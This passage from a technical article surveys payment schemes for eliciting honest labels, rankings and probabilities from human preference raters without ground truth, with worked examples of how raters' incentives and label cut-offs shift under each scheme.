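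The first property may be the hardest to achieve. Waggoner and Chen proved that no payment that depends only on raters' reports can remove every uninformative equilibrium. So either the property means something weaker than that, or the company would need another source of information. Manyika and colleagues propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement and write that they hope to prove it can satisfy all three properties. They don't appear to have published a proof since, so the framework is still a research plan that a company can't yet adopt as a payment.

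### Raters who care about more than average pay

The guarantees so far concern average pay. Many employers instead pay a fixed bonus for scores above a cutoff, or stop hiring raters whose scores are too low, and some raters dislike risk. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that honesty may not be the best choice in these cases.

One of their examples concerns the correlated agreement mechanism of Shnayder and colleagues. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that each rater sees High on 80% of answers, and that two raters judge the same two answers. Each report earns a point if it matches the other rater's report on the same answer and loses a point if it matches the other rater's report on the other answer. The company averages the results for a rater's two reports. An honest rater scores 1 about 10.9% of the time, −1 about 2.9% of the time, and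 0 otherwise, while a rater who always says High always scores 0. Honest reporting has the higher average score, but a rater who would be dropped for a negative score is safer always saying High.

Other payment schemes give raters a reason to gamble. The Peer Truth Serum pays more when a rater matches a peer on a rarer report, so in this example a match on Low might earn $5 and a match on High $1.25. An honest rater wins the $5 on 8% of answers. A rater who always reports Low wins it on 20%, but their average pay falls from $1.25 to $1.

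Zhang, Pennock and colleagues propose a stricter standard called stochastically dominant truthfulness. When peers are honest, a rater must be at least as likely to reach any given score by being honest as by using any other strategy. Honesty is then the best choice for any rater who prefers higher scores, regardless of the employer's cutoff or the rater's attitude to risk.

A company can make any truthful payment with bounded scores meet this standard by turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, as the binarized scoring rule does, but luck then plays a bigger part. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues measure this by sensitivity, the rate at which a rater's average score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. For simple matching on 100 items, replacing the score with a single lottery cuts sensitivity to a tenth. Holding a separate lottery for each group of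 items recovers part of the loss.

### Enforced agreement

Their other solution, enforced agreement, avoids the lottery. The company decides in advance how many times each report should appear in a rater's batch. If the rater uses one report too often, the company flips some of those reports at random. It then pays for simple matches with a peer, but can still train on the original reports.

Suppose a rater sees High on eight answers and Low on two, and the company's target is also eight High and two Low. If the peer is honest, an honest rater can expect 7.6 matches. Under simple output agreement, calling all ten High would raise this to 8.0. Under enforced agreement, the company would flip two of the ten reports to Low at random, and the expected number of matches would fall to 6.8. The rater can't increase the number of High reports that count, so they do best by reporting Low on the two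 answers where they saw Low.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues prove that when there are two possible reports, enforced agreement meets the stricter standard for any target if raters' signals are positively correlated. They also ran simulations using real labels for whether chemical compounds were suitable to synthesise. Enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the payments that met the standard, unless the two reports were almost equally common. In a simulated workforce of 50 raters, combining it with a fixed bonus for scores above a cutoff was cheaper than any truthful payment that rose steadily with the score. The saving was larger when the employer wanted more effort.

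The exception matters for preference data. If a company randomises the positions of two answers, "the first is better" and "the second is better" should be about equally common. Raters then have no majority report to overuse, so enforced agreement adds little to simple matching.

It also doesn't extend well to graded reports. With three possible reports, the proof requires a peer to be equally likely to give any one of them whichever of the other two the rater saw. On a scale of "A better", "tie" and "B better", a peer is surely more likely to say "A better" when the rater sees a tie than when the rater prefers B. A company that knows all the correlations can still make honesty the best choice on average, but not for every cutoff. Even with two reports, the standard doesn't cover bonuses for the highest-ranked raters. Raters' scores are correlated, and a strategy that lowers a rater's score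 can still increase their chance of beating the others.

### Paying for agreement on a ranking

Simple matching failed for High and Low because a rater who saw Low still expected the peer to say High. A rater who prefers A to B has no such reason to expect a peer to prefer B, if the answers seemed equally promising beforehand. In the example with three answers, two raters who judge the same pair agree 69% of the time. Chen, Feng and colleagues use this property to pay for whole rankings in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026).

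The payment treats a ranking as a list of pairwise comparisons. A rater gains a point for each pair that a peer puts in the same order and loses a point for each pair in the opposite order. The mechanism is named after the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs in opposite order. If one rater ranks four answers A, B, C, D and a peer ranks them B, A, D, C, they agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two, so each scores 2 points.

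The main assumption is stochastic order consistency. If a rater's impressions put two answers in their true order, swapping those two impressions must never make the full set of impressions more likely, whatever the rater thinks of the other answers. Several standard ranking models satisfy this, including one that extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. Raters can also differ in accuracy, which Chen, Feng and Yu's payment doesn't allow for. The assumption can fail if raters occasionally make very large errors.

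Under this assumption, honest ranking meets the stricter standard of Zhang, Pennock and colleagues. A series of swaps between neighbouring answers can turn any false ranking into the honest one. Each swap changes the order of only one pair, and peers are more likely to agree with the corrected order than with the false one. Chen and colleagues prove that each swap improves the rater's chances of reaching any given score. The result holds even if the rater knows much more about the answers than a ranking can express.

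The same payment works for tiers whose sizes the company fixes in advance, such as three answers to accept, four borderline and three to reject. Pairs of answers in the same tier don't count. If raters only have to pick the best three of ten answers, the score is 10 times the number of picks they share, minus 9, so it runs from −9 for no shared picks to 21 for three.

Not every rater has to see every answer. The company can score each rater against one randomly chosen peer on the pairs they both saw. This is less flexible than the bonus-penalty payment, because at least two raters have to judge the same pair.

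If all raters submitted the same fixed ranking, they would agree on every pair and earn the maximum. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues propose shuffling the answers separately for each rater, so that "first" and "second" no longer refer to the same answers. They also suggest rephrasing the answers, but that seems risky when the wording is part of what raters judge. They prove that, with shuffling, honesty pays more than any other set of strategies that doesn't depend on the labels, apart from everyone reversing their ranking. As with Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, raters could still coordinate on something visible, such as length. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, giving the example of people who rank peer reviews by the authors' institutions.

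In simulations with 25 raters and 30 items, honest rankings earned more than random ones across the whole range of scores, as the theory predicts. As the number of items grew, the Kendall tau payment was also more sensitive to a rater's accuracy than the alternatives, including enforced agreement and a version of the bonus-penalty payment that treated pairs as independent items. This setting favours the Kendall tau payment because a ranking of 30 items contains 435 comparisons. A rater who sees two or three chatbot answers provides far fewer, so the advantage might be much smaller.

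On the SUSHI data, real rankings usually earned more than random, partly shuffled, fixed or reversed ones, but not at every score. Average pay fell steadily as the researchers made more random swaps in a person's ranking. These results are encouraging because sushi preferences don't have to follow the model, but the tests again leave out the tempting strategy of reporting the popular order.

### When raters want different things

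Both payments for comparisons assume that raters are noisy observers of one underlying order. This is reasonable when raters check which answer has the correct date, but much less so when they compare replies to the user who wrote "I'm struggling with a loss". Suppose 70% of raters rank a secular reply first, a neutral one second and a religious one last, while the other 30% have the opposite order. Under simple matching, a rater in the minority who honestly reports preferring the religious reply to the secular one has a 30% chance of agreeing with a random peer. If a match earns a dollar and a mismatch costs one, the rater loses 40 cents on average by being honest and earns 40 cents by lying.

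The bonus-penalty payment gives the same result. If the rater honestly reports preferring the religious reply, they have a 30% chance of a bonus, because 30% of peers prefer the neutral reply to the secular one, and a 70% chance of a penalty, because 70% prefer the neutral reply to the religious one. A rater who didn't know they were in the minority might report honestly at first, but would gradually learn from their pay to report the majority's view. The company would then see more agreement than exists.

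Chen, Feng and Yu consider their assumption reasonable for judging the quality of language model outputs but expect it to fail for polarised questions, such as political ones. Preference datasets contain both kinds of question. The SUSHI results suggest that ordinary differences in taste needn't ruin most people's incentives, but about a fifth of the 5,000 people would have earned nothing or lost money. Some of them were probably unlucky in the triples they drew, but people with sufficiently unusual tastes would lose money however many triples the researchers used.

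A company could score raters only against peers with similar values, much as the Last.fm test used friends. Each group would then have an incentive to report its own order, and the company would have to decide how to combine these orders. It would also need a reliable way to identify the groups. Raters could gain by joining whichever group was easiest to predict.

### What an order reveals about strength

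Raters don't report how sure they are under any of these payments. A surer rater can usually expect to earn more, but does best by giving the same report as a rater who leans only slightly the same way. The company therefore learns which response a rater prefers, or how they rank several, and has to infer the strength of the preference from something else.

One could estimate preference strength from the share of raters who choose each answer, as the Bradley-Terry model does. Paying raters to report honestly makes that share more trustworthy, but it can't show how confident each rater was if they reported only their choice.

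Rankings provide slightly more information, because answers further apart in a ranking tend to differ more in quality. In the example with three answers, raters preferred the better of two neighbouring answers 75% of the time and preferred the best answer to the worst 90% of the time. But the distance between two answers also depends on which other answers are ranked. Adding two mediocre answers between A and B moves them further apart without changing how much better A is. Tiers of fixed size have a similar problem, since a rater who must reject three of ten answers has to do so even if all ten are excellent. Letting raters choose the sizes would fix this, but Chen and colleagues' proof wouldn't cover it, and raters could gain by shifting where they draw the line between tiers.

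A company could better estimate preference strength by mixing in reference answers with known flaws, such as one with a spelling mistake and another with a dangerous dose. If a rater ranks a new answer between the two, the company learns roughly how serious the new answer's faults are. But raters who recognise the reference answers will know in advance where others are likely to rank them, which breaks the assumption that all the answers seem equally promising. The company would have to make the references look like ordinary answers and replace them often.

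## What happens when raters know more than they can report

A ranking leaves out most of what a rater notices, but raters can rank responses without sorting the differences between them into categories. To use labels such as "slightly better" and "much better", they have to decide where one ends and the next begins, since they see differences of every size. Paying them for agreement can change where they set that cutoff.

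Most of the peer payments described so far assume that a rater sees either High or Low and then chooses what to report. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) instead treat each rater's signal as a number, such as an impression of how good an answer is. The company announces a cut-off and asks raters to say High if their number is above it and Low otherwise. An honest rater applies the announced cut-off, but several payments that reward honesty when there are only two signals no longer do so in this setting.

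### A cut-off that drifts

In their main example, each rater's signal is the item's true quality plus the rater's own error. Both come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An unusually high impression is therefore, on average, half quality and half error, so a rater who sees $x$ expects a peer to see only $x/2$. The rater's estimate of the chance that a peer is above a cut-off $\tau$ is

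$$\Pr(\text{peer} > \tau \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{x/2 - \tau}{\sqrt{1.5}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the company announces a cut-off of 0.1 and pays a dollar for each match, as in output agreement. A rater who sees 0.11 should say High, but expects the peer to see about 0.055 and puts the chance that the peer sees more than 0.1 at about 0.48. Low is more likely to match, so the rater says Low.

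An analysis with only two signals misses this problem because it averages over everyone above the cut-off. Most of them are well above it, and as a group they match an honest peer almost two thirds of the time by reporting High. Only raters near the cut-off want to switch their reports.

If everyone else uses a cut-off of 0.1, a rater does best by saying High only above 0.2, where the expected peer signal reaches 0.1. If everyone moves to 0.2, the best cut-off becomes 0.4. Frongillo and colleagues assume that only a small share of raters adjusts at a time, so the cut-off rises gradually. If 10% adjust in each round, it rises by 10% per round, from 0.1 to about 1 after 24 rounds and past 2 after 32. The share of items that raters call High falls from 47% at the start to 24% after 24 rounds and 7% after 32. Eventually everyone always says Low. If the announced cut-off is below 0, it drifts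 down until everyone always says High.

A cut-off can be an equilibrium only if a rater exactly at it is indifferent between the two reports. Otherwise, raters just to one side of it would gain by switching. Under output agreement, a rater at the cut-off must therefore think a peer is equally likely to be above or below it. Since the rater expects the peer's number to be half their own, this happens only at 0. Even that equilibrium is unstable, because if the cut-off moves to 0.01, the best reply is 0.02, and the cut-off keeps moving away from 0.

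The drift could be slow in practice. The rater at 0.11 gains only about 3 cents per dollar at stake by saying Low, which few people would notice. The model also treats a mixture of cut-offs as if everyone used their average, and assumes that the raters who adjust know where that average is. More accurate raters would slow the drift further. If the correlation between two raters' signals were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the best reply to a cut-off of 0.1 would be about 0.11. The direction of the incentive wouldn't change, though, and Frongillo and colleagues expect careless raters to be the most likely to move the cut-off.

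### Payments that pull the cut-off to the middle

Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, which subtracts agreement on different items, reverses the drift. Suppose the company wants a strict standard and announces a cut-off of 1, so that only the top 24% of items should be High. A rater who places an item exactly at the cut-off thinks there is a 34% chance that a peer will say High, compared with 24% for an unrelated item. On average, the rater therefore gains 10 cents per dollar at stake by saying High and loses 10 cents by saying Low. Saying High is also more profitable for items somewhat below the cut-off, and a rater who expects peers to use a cut-off of 1 earns the most by using 0.27.

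If 10% of raters adjust in each round, the share of High reports rises from 24% to 37% after ten rounds and 44% after twenty. It settles at 50%, where the cut-off is 0. This equilibrium is stable, while always saying High and always saying Low are now unstable. The payment has kept the labels informative, but raters no longer apply the company's strict standard.

Frongillo and colleagues find the same equilibrium for two more complex payments. One is the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which also asks raters to predict other raters' reports. The other is Kong's determinant payment, which they analyse assuming that raters apply one cut-off to every item.

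| Payment | Best reply when peers use a cut-off of 1 | Where the cut-off ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 2 | Everyone says Low |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.27 | 0 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | 0.38 | 0 |
| Determinant payment | 0.27 | 0 |

The determinant payment has another weakness if raters can see all four items before reporting. Suppose a rater sees 10, −10, −10 and −1, and the cut-off is 0. The honest reports are High, Low, Low, Low. They earn nothing, because the payment is zero whenever a rater gives both items in a pair the same label. If the rater calls the last item High instead, there is roughly a 30% chance that the peer does too, and then both earn the full dollar. This lie is profitable because the rater knows that −1 is a close call and −10 isn't; a rater who saw only High or Low would gain nothing from it.

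The company has more choice of cut-off if quality falls into clusters. With two well-separated clusters and accurate raters, even output agreement has a stable cut-off in the gap, because few raters' judgments fall near it. With clusters centred on −2, 0 and 2, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment has stable cut-offs near −1 and 1, and the company could start raters near whichever it prefers. Quality might cluster like this when raters label whether an answer contains a particular factual error. Helpfulness probably varies more smoothly, and skewed quality only shifts the single stable cut-off towards the longer tail.

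Coarser perception also helps somewhat. For example, if raters can distinguish only six ordered levels, a cut-off halfway up the scale is stable even under output agreement, although a large enough disturbance still leads all raters to give the same report. Other cut-offs become stable only when raters are very accurate. In all these cases, a company can choose only among the cut-offs that the pattern of signals makes stable.

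### Collecting more categories and merging them

Frongillo and colleagues propose asking raters to use more categories than the company needs and merging the categories afterwards. The company pays for the detailed reports with the correlated agreement mechanism, which can count two different reports as a match. Shnayder and colleagues use observed correlations to decide which reports match. Because those correlations change when the cut-offs between categories move, Frongillo and colleagues fix the list of matches in advance.

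Suppose raters use four categories, and identical or neighbouring categories count as a match. In the running example, the three boundaries settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The company can then label as High the top category (about 30% of items), the top two (50%) or the top three (70%). Merging categories this way doesn't change the raters' incentives, because their pay depends on the original four.

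This lets the company choose among three standards, but it can't set any standard it likes. No merger of these four categories makes High mean the best 10%, for example. The boundaries also depend on how noisy the raters are, which the company may not know.

The scoring has to suit the number of categories. If neighbouring categories count as matches, the middle of three categories matches everything, so its reward and penalty always cancel out and raters stop using it. Requiring exact matches can preserve three categories, but only if the variance of raters' errors is at most about two thirds of the variance in quality. The limit falls to about a quarter for four categories, and the required accuracy rises steeply as the company adds more. Even accurate raters can end up using just two labels if they start too far from the right boundaries. Counting neighbours as matches is therefore safer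 when raters are noisy. These results come from simulations with normally distributed signals, not from paid raters.

### What this could do to "slightly better" and "much better"

We can use Frongillo and colleagues' model to guess what might happen to preference labels, although they don't study these labels. The signal would be how much better A seems than B, with 0 meaning they seem equally good. Four categories would then correspond to "B much better", "B slightly better", "A slightly better" and "A much better".

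Suppose the guidelines reserve "much better" for the clearest 10% of cases on each side, which puts the boundaries at about −1.81 and 1.81. The company counts neighbouring labels as matches. A rater who sees 1.5 should say "A slightly better", but the expected payment for that label is 8 cents per dollar at stake, compared with 23 cents for "A much better". "Slightly" matches three of the four labels, so when "much" is rare, "slightly" matches nearly everything and the penalty cancels most of the reward. Raters would move the boundaries inwards to about −0.73 and 0.73, and call about 61% of pairs "much better" instead of 20%.

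With those labels, "much better" would still indicate a larger difference than "slightly better", but a smaller one than it should under the guidelines. Any training method that gives "much better" a fixed numerical value would then overstate many of the differences.

A reward model can partly adapt to shifts in how raters use strength labels. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train one that learns the boundaries between labels from the data. When they moved some or all of the training labels by one level, the model's average score on a standard benchmark stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. The benchmark only checks which answer the model scores higher, so this is better evidence that the model still learns which answer raters prefer than that it learns how strongly they prefer it. Drift during data collection would also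 be harder to correct for than a constant shift, because the same label would mean different things in early and late batches. The model learns one set of boundaries for the whole dataset, but a company worried about drift could fit a separate set for each batch.

A plain choice between A and B should be much safer. Its natural boundary is 0, and the boundary settles there anyway under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. Shuffling the order of the answers separately for each rater should protect the choice even under output agreement, as long as the company matches raters on the answer they chose and not on its position. In the Gaussian example, a rater's best reply is then to pick the answer that seems better. Shuffling doesn't protect strength labels in this way, because "much" means the same thing in either order. The rankings and fixed-size tiers that Chen and colleagues pay for avoid the problem,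 because they leave raters no boundary to move.

### How to test for drift

People can change what a label covers when they are paid to coordinate. Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, had online workers invent names for a continuous range of shapes. One player named a shape, and if a partner picked it out from three, both earned 10 cents. In six groups of 24, the researchers trained 37% of the players to use rare names, such as "sumo" for shapes that people usually called "crab". The rare names became dominant in every group. The game rewarded players for telling shapes apart, so it is only loosely comparable to output agreement. The players also had no guidelines to follow.

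A test on preference data could give one group of raters a strict definition of "much better" and another a lenient one. Within each group, some raters would receive flat pay, some would be paid by output agreement, and others by a version of correlated agreement that counts neighbouring labels as matches. Each batch would include disguised test pairs in which one answer has a known number of planted errors. Researchers would track, over many batches, how many errors it takes before half the raters say "much better".

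If the theory is right, the strict and lenient groups should keep different standards under flat pay and converge under correlated agreement. The researchers should separately measure how well the labels predict the number of planted errors. Under output agreement, this accuracy should eventually fall as raters converge on one label. Under correlated agreement, it could stay high while the boundary between labels moves, so a company that checked only whether its labels were informative would miss the change.

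The flat-pay group matters because boundaries also move for reasons unrelated to money. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes a well-known tendency to report a target less readily when it is rare, but also experiments that found the opposite. The meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* found that these shifts grow roughly in line with the difference in how common the target is, and that feedback makes them larger. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, participants counted more symptoms as mental illness when clear cases became rarer, although the effects were small.

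A language model that improves during data collection could cause a similar shift, because serious errors would become rarer. The test should therefore keep the mix of easy and hard pairs constant. The flat-pay raters should also see the same agreement scores as the others, without being paid for them, so the comparison isolates the effect of the money.

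## Eliciting probabilities and predictions without a known answer

Asking raters for a number, such as 75%, avoids the problem of drifting labels because they don't have to decide where "slightly better" ends and "much better" begins. The employer still needs a way to pay for the right number when nobody knows the answer. Under some rules, the employer pays raters to predict what their peers will report. Under others, raters give the probability that an answer is right, and the employer scores it against a stand-in for the truth built from peers' reports.

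### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec of MIT published the Bayesian Truth Serum in 2004. Each rater answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of raters will choose each answer. Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, writes the score as a sum of two parts. A rater who chooses answer $k$ and predicts the shares $y_1, \dots, y_m$ receives

$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}}_{\text{information score}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}$$

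where $\bar x_j$ is the share of raters who actually choose answer $j$, and $\bar y_j$ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for it.

The information score is positive when an answer is more common than raters predicted. If 30% of raters choose B and everyone predicted 20%, those who chose B score $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The 70% who chose A score $\ln(0.7/0.8)$, or about −0.13. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. In this example, everyone loses about 0.03 for predicting 20% instead of 30%.

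The information score rewards honesty because a rater's own view is evidence about what other people think. In the earlier High/Low example, raters who see Low expect 40% of others to see it too, while raters who see High expect only 15% to see Low. A rater who sees Low expects the average prediction for Low to be below 40%, because the raters who saw High will predict 15%. That rater therefore expects Low to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the average prediction. For the same reason, a rater who sees High expects High to be surprisingly common.

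In a large group of honest raters, a rater who sees Low expects an information score of 0.19 for reporting Low and −0.51 for reporting High. This rater still thinks the answer is probably good, in which case reporting Low scores −0.21. But if the answer is bad, reporting Low scores 0.90, because Low reports are then more common than raters predicted. Under output agreement, the same rater did better by reporting High.

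The rule can also favour a well-informed minority. In Prelec's example, a survey asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which it isn't. 33% of people said no, but on average people predicted that only 23% would, so "no" has an information score of 0.36 and "yes" has −0.14. Those who knew the answer also knew that many others would get it wrong. The two sides were about equally confident, so asking people how sure they were would not have shown which side was right. A rater who looks up a date that most people won't check is in a similar position.

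Prelec proves that honesty is the only strict equilibrium in an infinitely large group, apart from relabellings of the answers. An equilibrium is strict if anyone who deviates from it loses money. The proof assumes that raters share a prior, but the company doesn't have to know it, as it does under Miller and colleagues' rule. Uninformative equilibria still exist. For example, if everyone tosses a coin and predicts 50%, nobody gains or loses by changing their answer.

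### Making it work with three raters

Companies rarely collect hundreds of judgements of the same pair, and the original rule can fail in small groups. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three raters. Applied to chatbot answers, the example has an answer with a 70% chance of being good, and each rater has an 80% chance of seeing High if it is good and a 10% chance if it is bad. A rater who sees High puts the chance that another rater saw High at 76%, and one who sees Low puts it at 34%.

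The finite version of the rule adds one imaginary vote for each answer to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With three raters, each calculation counts only one real vote, so the observed share of High can only be 33% or 67%. Even if that vote is High, the observed share is below the 76% that an honest High rater predicts. A rater who sees High therefore expects to lose 0.45 by being honest and to gain 0.30 by reporting Low.

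Witkowski and Parkes's robust version replaces the information score. To score one rater, the company takes a second rater's prediction and moves it up if the first rater reported High, or down if they reported Low. The prediction moves by its distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. The company then pays the first rater the Brier score of this adjusted prediction against a third rater's answer. It also pays a Brier score for the first rater's own prediction.

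Suppose the first and third raters see High and the second sees Low. The first rater's report of High moves the second rater's prediction up from 34% to 68%, which earns the first rater 0.90. The first rater's own prediction of 76% earns another 0.94. On average, a rater who sees High earns 0.79 from the adjusted prediction by reporting High and 0.66 by reporting Low. Seeing High makes the first rater think High is more likely than the second rater predicts, whatever the second rater saw. Moving the prediction up thus brings it closer to the first rater's belief than moving it down would, and the Brier rule pays more for a closer forecast. The payments are never negative.

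This version handles only two answers. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, by Radanovic and Faltings, extends it to more, although the payments can become very large. In principle, a company could then offer confidence bands as the answers, such as "60% to 80% sure". Raters would have a reason to choose their true band if people in different bands expected their peers to answer differently. But the boundaries between bands might move, as Frongillo and colleagues found for High and Low under the robust rule. Raters who choose their band honestly can also still be overconfident.

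### Reporting a point on a continuous scale

*Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals*, by Radanovic and Faltings (2014), removes the bands. Its method is based on the idea that raters who saw the same thing should make the same prediction about others. Each rater earns a proper score for their prediction and pays a fine if their answer matches a peer's but the two predictions are too far apart.

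In the High/Low example, a rater who sees Low might report High but honestly predict that 60% of peers will say High. There is then a 60% chance that the rater's peer saw High and predicted 85%, in which case the rater pays the fine. The rater could avoid the fine by predicting 85% too, but this less accurate prediction would lose about 6 cents per dollar at stake, the same as a lie costs under Miller and colleagues' rule.

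In the continuous version, a rater could enter a number for how much better A seems than B and a forecast of the number a peer will enter. If impressions follow a normal distribution, the forecast needs only a mean and a variance, so the rater enters three numbers. The company draws an interval of random width, up to 1, centred on the rater's number. If the peer's number falls inside the interval, the two forecasts should be similar, and the rater pays a fine if they differ by more than a certain tolerance. The tolerance shrinks with the interval, so even a tiny exaggeration risks a fine.

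That risk can be extremely small. In the Gaussian example used for drifting cut-offs, a rater who sees 1.5 expects a peer to see 0.75. With the tolerance that Radanovic and Faltings derive for normal distributions, a rater who forecasts honestly but enters 3 pays the fine about 3% of the time, while one who enters 1.6 pays it about once in 80,000 comparisons. A stricter tolerance would catch more exaggeration but could eventually penalise honest raters. In practice, the fine would deter only large exaggerations.

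The rule also depends on raters having the same prior. Suppose one rater expects A and B to be equally good on average, sees a difference of 1.5 and forecasts 0.75 for a peer. Another expects A to be better by 1 on average, sees a difference of 0.5 and also forecasts 0.75. The two raters have the same beliefs about their peers, so if a payment makes 1.5 the best number for the first to enter, it also makes 1.5 the best for the second, who saw 0.5. Radanovic and Faltings prove that if raters can have different normal priors, no payment based on a number and a forecast can always make honesty strictly best. Different priors are less of a problem when raters choose from a fixed list of answers, provided that raters who saw the same thing make more similar predictions than raters who saw different things.

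Preference raters probably have different priors, because some have seen far more model outputs than others. They would also need to agree on what a difference of 1.5 means. The payment can't create that agreement, so the guidelines would have to include worked examples.

### Scoring against a panel's average

Proxy scoring asks for a probability and nothing else. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, designed it so that an organisation can score forecasts immediately instead of waiting for the outcome. The employer applies a rule such as Brier's but replaces the true outcome with a proxy. If the proxy is a panel's average probability $m$, a rater who reports $q$ can earn

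$$1-(q-m)^2$$

The rater's expected score is highest when $q$ equals the panel average they expect, which may differ from their own belief. Suppose the panel's average always gives 80% to the right answer. A rater who is 75% sure that A is right then expects the panel's average for A to be 65%, since $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$. Reporting 65% therefore pays best, and an honest report of 75% loses half a cent on average from a 50-cent bonus. Many people would ignore a loss that small, but it grows with the square of the gap between the report and the expected average. The rater who looked up a date and expects a panel average of 40% loses the same 17 cents as before.

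Scoring raters against the panel's mean rewards honesty only if each rater expects that mean to equal their own probability. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules, argues that it is enough for everyone to think the mean is a better estimate of the truth than their own belief. But the panel above is far more accurate than the rater who is 75% sure, and that rater still does best by reporting 65%.

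The problem gets worse if the employer pays panel members the same way. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be right, and each rater independently gets a hint that is correct 75% of the time. Honest raters would report 75% for the answer their hint favours. But a rater whose hint favours A knows that each other rater has only a 62.5% chance of having the same hint, so they expect the others' reports for A to average about 56%, and they report that. If everyone does this, the best report falls to about 52%, and then to just over 50%. Eventually everyone reports 50%, so the reports contain no information.

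Witkowski and colleagues suggest using an extremised mean, which pushes the average away from 50%. In the example with hints, a large honest panel would average 62.5% for A if A is right and 37.5% if A is wrong. Pushing these averages to 100% and 0% would recover the truth, and a rater who is 75% sure would then do best by reporting 75%. The right amount of pushing depends on how much the raters' information overlaps, which the employer may not know. Extremising also makes the average less accurate when most raters are mistaken, so the rater who looked up the date would be scored against a number even lower than 40%.

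Witkowski and colleagues tested their rule on data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found it competitive with ordinary proper scoring when there were few questions. This supports using proxies to identify accurate forecasters early, but it is weaker evidence about what forecasters would report if their pay depended on proxy scores from the start.

### Scoring one group against another

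Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, divides raters into groups. As Lehmann describes it, the employer pays each rater according to how close their group's median report is to another group's. Lehmann calls this output agreement between groups, and suggests that groups would find it harder than pairs to collude on a simple answer.

Using the median limits what a rater can gain by exaggerating. Suppose a rater wants the group's figure to be 65% but expects the others to average 60%. If the employer used the mean, the rater could report well above 65% to raise the mean. With the median, the rater can report 65%, because a more extreme report would either make no difference or push the median past the target.

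But the target is still the other group's expected median. A rater who is 75% sure and expects that median to be 65% wants their own group to report 65%. Each rater's incentive is also weak, because a single report often leaves the median unchanged and every member shares the result. In a large group, a rater could reasonably decide that careful work isn't worth the effort.

### Correcting for peers' mistakes

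Surrogate scoring rules estimate how often peers are wrong and adjust the payment to cancel those errors out. Let $S_A(q)$ and $S_B(q)$ be the Brier scores that a report of $q$ for A would earn if A or B were right. If a peer picks the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever answer is right, the rater earns

$$\frac{(1-e)\,S_A(q)-e\,S_B(q)}{1-2e}$$

when the peer picks A. When the peer picks B, $S_A$ and $S_B$ swap places. Averaged over the peer's mistakes, the payment is exactly what the rater would have earned if the employer had known the answer.

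Suppose peers are wrong 20% of the time. A rater who is 75% sure of A expects a 65% chance that a peer picks A. Under the surrogate rule, a report of 75% earns 1.10 if the peer picks A and 0.27 if the peer picks B, for an average of 0.8125. A report of 65% earns 0.98 if the peer picks A and 0.48 if the peer picks B, for an average of 0.8025. Both averages match those the ordinary Brier rule gives when the answer is known, so the rater does best by reporting their real confidence.

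The correction makes pay more variable. If peers are wrong 20% of the time, a report of 100% earns 1.33 or −0.33 instead of 1 or 0. If they are wrong 40% of the time, it earns 3 or −2. An employer could add a base payment to keep everyone's earnings positive, but raters would still need many scored comparisons before their pay reflected their accuracy.

The employer can estimate the error rate from how often peers agree. In the High/Low example, the pattern of agreement implies that about 92% of answers were good and that raters were right about 86% of the time, assuming they made both kinds of mistake equally often. If those rates differ, the employer needs at least three judgements per item and a slightly longer formula.

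These estimates assume that peers make mistakes independently and that an average error rate applies to each comparison. Neither is true when most raters miss the same wrong date. If the employer assumes a 20% error rate, the rater who checked the date earns the most by reporting 33%, which is even further from the truth than 40%. An employer who could identify such comparisons in advance could estimate a separate error rate for them.

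### Which number each rule elicits

The rules differ in which meaning of a graded report they elicit:

| Rule | Confidence that A is right | Expected agreement | Preference strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | Only as a category, if the answers are confidence bands | Yes, from the prediction | Only as a category, if the answers are grades |
| Radanovic and Faltings's continuous rule | No, if raters report strength | A forecast of peers' ratings | Yes, if raters share a scale and a prior |
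| Proxy scoring | Only if the rater expects the proxy to match their own belief | The expected panel average | No |
| Reciprocal scoring | Only if the rater expects the other group's median to match their own belief | The other group's expected median | No |
| Surrogate scoring | Yes, if the estimated error rates are right for that comparison | No | No |

The Bayesian Truth Serum suits a company that wants both a rater's own judgement and a forecast of how other raters will answer. A rater who chooses A but predicts that only 40% of peers will choose it may have noticed something others missed. The company still doesn't know whether this rater is 60% or 99% sure of A.

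Surrogate scoring is the most direct way to elicit that confidence, but only when the guidelines determine which answer is right. A question of values, such as how to reply to a bereaved user, has no error rate to estimate, and treating the minority as mistaken would again push its members to side with the majority.

Predicting peers' choices can't show how much better an answer is, because people can agree more about a typing error than about a wrong drug dose, even though the dose matters more. A company could instead ask raters to predict their peers' strength ratings, but the forecasts would be no better than those ratings. If peers call every difference "much better", the most accurate forecast is also "much better", even when the difference is small.

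### Scoring language models by prediction

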